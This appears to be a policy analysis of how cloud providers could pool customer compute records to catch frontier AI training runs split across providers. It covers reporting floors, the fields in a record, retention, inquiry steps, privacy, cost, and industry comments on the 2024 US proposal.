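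No single piece reveals the figure it came from, but the total can. For example, if only two providers took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A better system would announce only whether the total had passed 100, the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP, but this would require a more complex calculation.

Heim and Egan's version would do less, because a provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using significant amounts of compute elsewhere. Heim and Egan do not define "near", but the earliest warning they suggest comes at 50% of the threshold. The customer in the example never passes 46% at any one provider, so it would be missed unless providers submitted customers for matching well below 50%.

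Encryption also cannot ensure that providers report their customers honestly. A provider could list a company it had never served to find out whether a rival served it, or omit one of its own valuable customers. An auditor could check the entries against contracts, but would then see some of the information that the encryption protects. Both papers recommend the technique without testing it on cloud records, so it is more a promising idea for a later version of the scheme than something a government could order next year.

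### What a record would contain

Egan and Heim list what a provider should find out about its customers, and Heim and colleagues describe the technical data that providers already have. A shared record could contain much less than all this. The table shows such a record for a provider in the example, assuming that the customer has lied about its purpose.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Registration number and country | Matches accounts at different providers |
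| Controlling owner | A unique number for each parent company or person in control | Connects subsidiaries |
| Final user | Same as customer | Identifies resellers |
| Chips | 15,000 H100s, with an identifier for the cluster | Prevents double counting |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | Shows which rentals overlap or follow one another |
| Estimated total | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilisation, measured) | Adds up to the size of a possible run |
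| Rate | 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second | Reveals a run split in time |
| Declared purpose | Serving a chatbot | Gives investigators a claim to check |
| Data sent outside | 2.4 petabytes, mostly to two other cloud companies | Suggests that separate jobs may be connected |

Running a chatbot involves sending short pieces of text to many users and rarely requires sending petabytes to two other cloud companies. The customer might be making backups, so the record would not prove that it was training a model, but it would justify asking the customer about the transfers.

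The record should state how the provider estimated total compute. If one provider assumed 34% utilisation and another assumed 60%, their totals for identical rentals would differ by a factor of about 1.8. Heim and colleagues consider standard reporting crucial for catching developers who split their work. Providers should also record orders they refuse, because the customer may take the same order to another company.

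Egan and Heim would have providers collect owners' home addresses and dates of birth. Providers could keep these details to themselves, since a unique number is enough to match an owner. An investigator with a good reason could ask for them.

The declared purpose is the least reliable field. BSA said providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers use large amounts of compute for. The i2Coalition, a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, asked the government in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. Relying on certifications would be acceptable for this field if providers still measured the number of chips, the dates and the traffic themselves.

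### How low, how often and for how long?

The reporting floor is the amount of compute at which a provider must send a record. It has to be lower than the legal threshold for a training run, or the parts of a split run will never reach the pool. If a run needs *T* operations and the floor is *F*, a developer can stay out of the records by using more than

**T / F**

providers. The table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP. It assumes 40% utilisation and the price of $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used in 2023.

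| Reporting floor | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Cost of renting them | Providers needed to stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 16,300 | $175 million | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | $35 million | 11 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 330 | $3.5 million | 101 |

The highest of these floors would miss the three-provider run. The lowest, which matches the threshold Seferis and Fist suggest for single jobs, would include many customers who spend only a few million dollars. A floor of 10^25 would be a reasonable compromise, because a developer would struggle to coordinate a run across the eleven providers needed to stay below it.

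The period over which providers count compute matters almost as much as the floor. If the count restarted every 90 days, a developer could stay below the floor by training more slowly. Counting over 18 months, the longest Seferis and Fist think a developer would wait, would prevent this. But a customer running only about 530 H100s continuously would reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the list would include many more ordinary businesses.

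Monthly reports of past usage would arrive too late in the example. The pooled total would be 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP on day 60, just under the threshold, and the next report would come on day 90, by which time the run would be finished. Providers should therefore report large bookings when customers sign them, and use the monthly reports to correct the estimates. This should be practical because, according to Heim and Egan, customers usually have to negotiate even for orders of just over 512 AI chips.

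The twice-yearly regional totals that Heim and Egan propose would cover usage below the floor. Providers probably track these figures already, and the totals would not identify anyone. But they would reveal a split run only in a small market. The 45,000 H100s in the example would nearly double the total in a region that had been renting 50,000. In a region that had been renting a million, the same chips would add 4.5%, which would be hard to notice when worldwide sales of AI compute are growing about 2.5-fold a year.

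The January 2024 proposal would have made providers keep customers' identity records for two years after an account closed or was last used. BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days. If a developer trained for six months with each of three providers in turn, closing each account as it moved on, BSA's limit would let the first provider delete its records in month 9, halfway through the run. The two-year rule would make it keep them until month 30, a year after the run ended. Longer retention matters most if providers hold the only copy. If an agency received short, regular reports, it could keep those while providers deleted the rest of their records sooner.

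### From a flag to an inspection

No single provider in the example would know enough to ask the right questions, so the agency or clearing house would have to begin the inquiry. It could proceed in five steps:

1. It checks for mistakes, such as counting a reseller and its customer twice or combining start-ups that merely share an investor.
2. It compares the customer's total with any runs that the customer has declared. If they agree, it closes the case.
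3. It asks the customer for an explanation. Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer who can show that it trained several smaller models instead of one large one.
4. If the explanation does not fit the records, it asks the providers for detailed telemetry and interviews the customer's engineers.
5. If serious doubts remain, it inspects the work and can order the providers to restrict the customer's access.

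Questioning a dishonest customer also warns them, and they could copy the partly trained model to another provider within hours. The agency should therefore tell providers to preserve their records before anyone contacts the customer.

Cutting off access by mistake would be expensive. At $5 per chip-hour, the customer in the example pays $5.4 million a day for its 45,000 chips. Heim and colleagues describe milder measures, such as slowing a customer's access or reducing the number of chips while an investigation continues, and would include an appeals process. Much of this would need new legal powers. Even the 2023 executive order, they point out, did not explicitly authorize the government to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

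Providers may also need pressure to report. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. For cloud providers, Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties for deliberate violations and suggest financial rewards for employees who report them.

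### What companies and policy institutes said in 2024

The comment period for the January 2024 proposal closed on 29 April (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). The Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, 2024). Many objections concern a much broader scheme than the record described above, because the proposal would have required identity checks on every foreign cloud customer, however small.

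Cloud companies mostly argued for a narrower rule. Amazon's cloud division raised security concerns, and Microsoft wanted the government to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft had nonetheless supported customer checks in principle, calling in 2023 for a know-your-customer scheme for powerful AI.

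Trade associations took a similar position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) acknowledged the national-security purpose of the identity checks but raised concerns. BSA accepted that such checks could play an important role in AI policy if they focused on the most capable models, and suggested requiring the AI reports only for foreign customers with access to very large amounts of compute, such as 10^26 operations. It also wanted customers, rather than providers, to file these reports. That would save providers some work but remove much of the benefit of involving them, because a developer hiding a training run is unlikely to report itself.

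Several respondents thought the proposal combined two different problems: foreign hackers renting American servers and companies training powerful models. BSA asked for separate rules, as did several trade associations, including the software industry group SIIA, in a joint letter. The Georgetown think tank CSET, in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* (2024), recommended proceeding only with the identity checks for now and asked the government to explain more clearly which risks the AI monitoring would address. CSET argued that a clear objective would help companies match their checks to the threat and help the government persuade allies to adopt similar rules. This criticism applies to any pool of compute records, because enforcing export controls requires reliable information about owners, while giving early warning requires prompt information about bookings.

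The proposal would have exempted providers from the identity checks if they had an approved programme for deterring abuse. The security and technology think tank IST (2024) saw potential in this alternative and discussed a "consortium" approach to it. Voluntary cooperation of this kind works better for stopping hackers than for tracking large training runs, because providers want to get rid of hackers but have good reason to keep a customer who rents 15,000 chips.

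### Surveillance, secrecy and theft

A government could use pooled compute records for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI, such as looking for tax evasion, favouring a domestic company or monitoring a political opponent's business. Heim and colleagues take this risk seriously, noting that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

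Their main reply is that monitoring frontier AI concerns a small number of large companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more strongly than companies. This is persuasive for records of chip-hours but less so for records about owners, who may be individuals. A statute could limit how officials use the records and punish those who exceed the limits, as laws on other sensitive records do. A clearing house or encrypted matching would protect privacy better, because it would keep records from officials who might misuse them.

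Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the bookings that a government needs for early warning would also reveal a developer's plans to its competitors. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, warned that collecting the data could also conflict with existing contracts and foreign privacy laws (USCBC, 2024). Congress could override the contracts, at least in American courts, but not the foreign laws. The best way to protect trade secrets is to send the records only to an agency that does not compete with anyone, and to leave out code, training data and model weights.

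The pooled records could also help a thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, find out which provider was holding a valuable unfinished model. BSA argues more generally that storing information for longer than necessary makes its holder a target, and cites guidance from the government's standards institute on collecting as little as possible. The short record would limit the damage, especially if it left out the data centre's location. But deleting records quickly would also help a developer hide a run by splitting it over many months, so a government would have to accept some risk of either theft or evasion.

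### Cost and customers who leave

Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect compute monitoring to cost far less because very few customers could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost at least $350 million on rented chips in 2023. This argument is strong if the scheme examines only customers above 10^26 FLOP. It is weaker at lower reporting thresholds, since a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover customers who spend a tenth as much. Chips also keep getting cheaper, which lets more customers afford runs above any fixed threshold.

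The costs would burden small providers most. SIIA expected the identity checks to increase costs, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. BSA explained that a provider would have to investigate all its customers to find out which were foreign, reading documents in several languages and searching for the customers' owners. A floor based on compute would avoid most of this work, since a small cloud company with one customer above the floor would send one record a month. Heim and colleagues still worry that regulation could strengthen the largest providers, and suggest that public agencies set common standards and support open-source tools.

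The tools would not help much if the information was false. USCBC pointed out that malicious customers can supply valid company documents, and SIIA also expected evasion. Their objection is well founded for identity checks, but the provider can still count the chips a customer rents, whoever the customer claims to be.

Several industry groups feared that customers would leave American providers. BSA noted that foreign competitors would not face the same duties, and the associations' joint letter warned that the privacy implications could reduce trust in American companies abroad. Heim and Egan think customers would leave slowly at first, because laws on where companies can store data and the advantages of a nearby data centre limit their choices.

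Cooperation with other countries would make leaving less attractive, but privacy law could make it difficult. The EU's highest court has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy, and privacy groups said they would challenge the replacement. For close allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report customers to the customers' own governments. A provider would report a French customer to the French government, for example, which would then share an agreed part of the information with the US government. This might satisfy privacy law more easily, but the records of a run split between an American and a French company would also be split between the two governments, which would have to match them.
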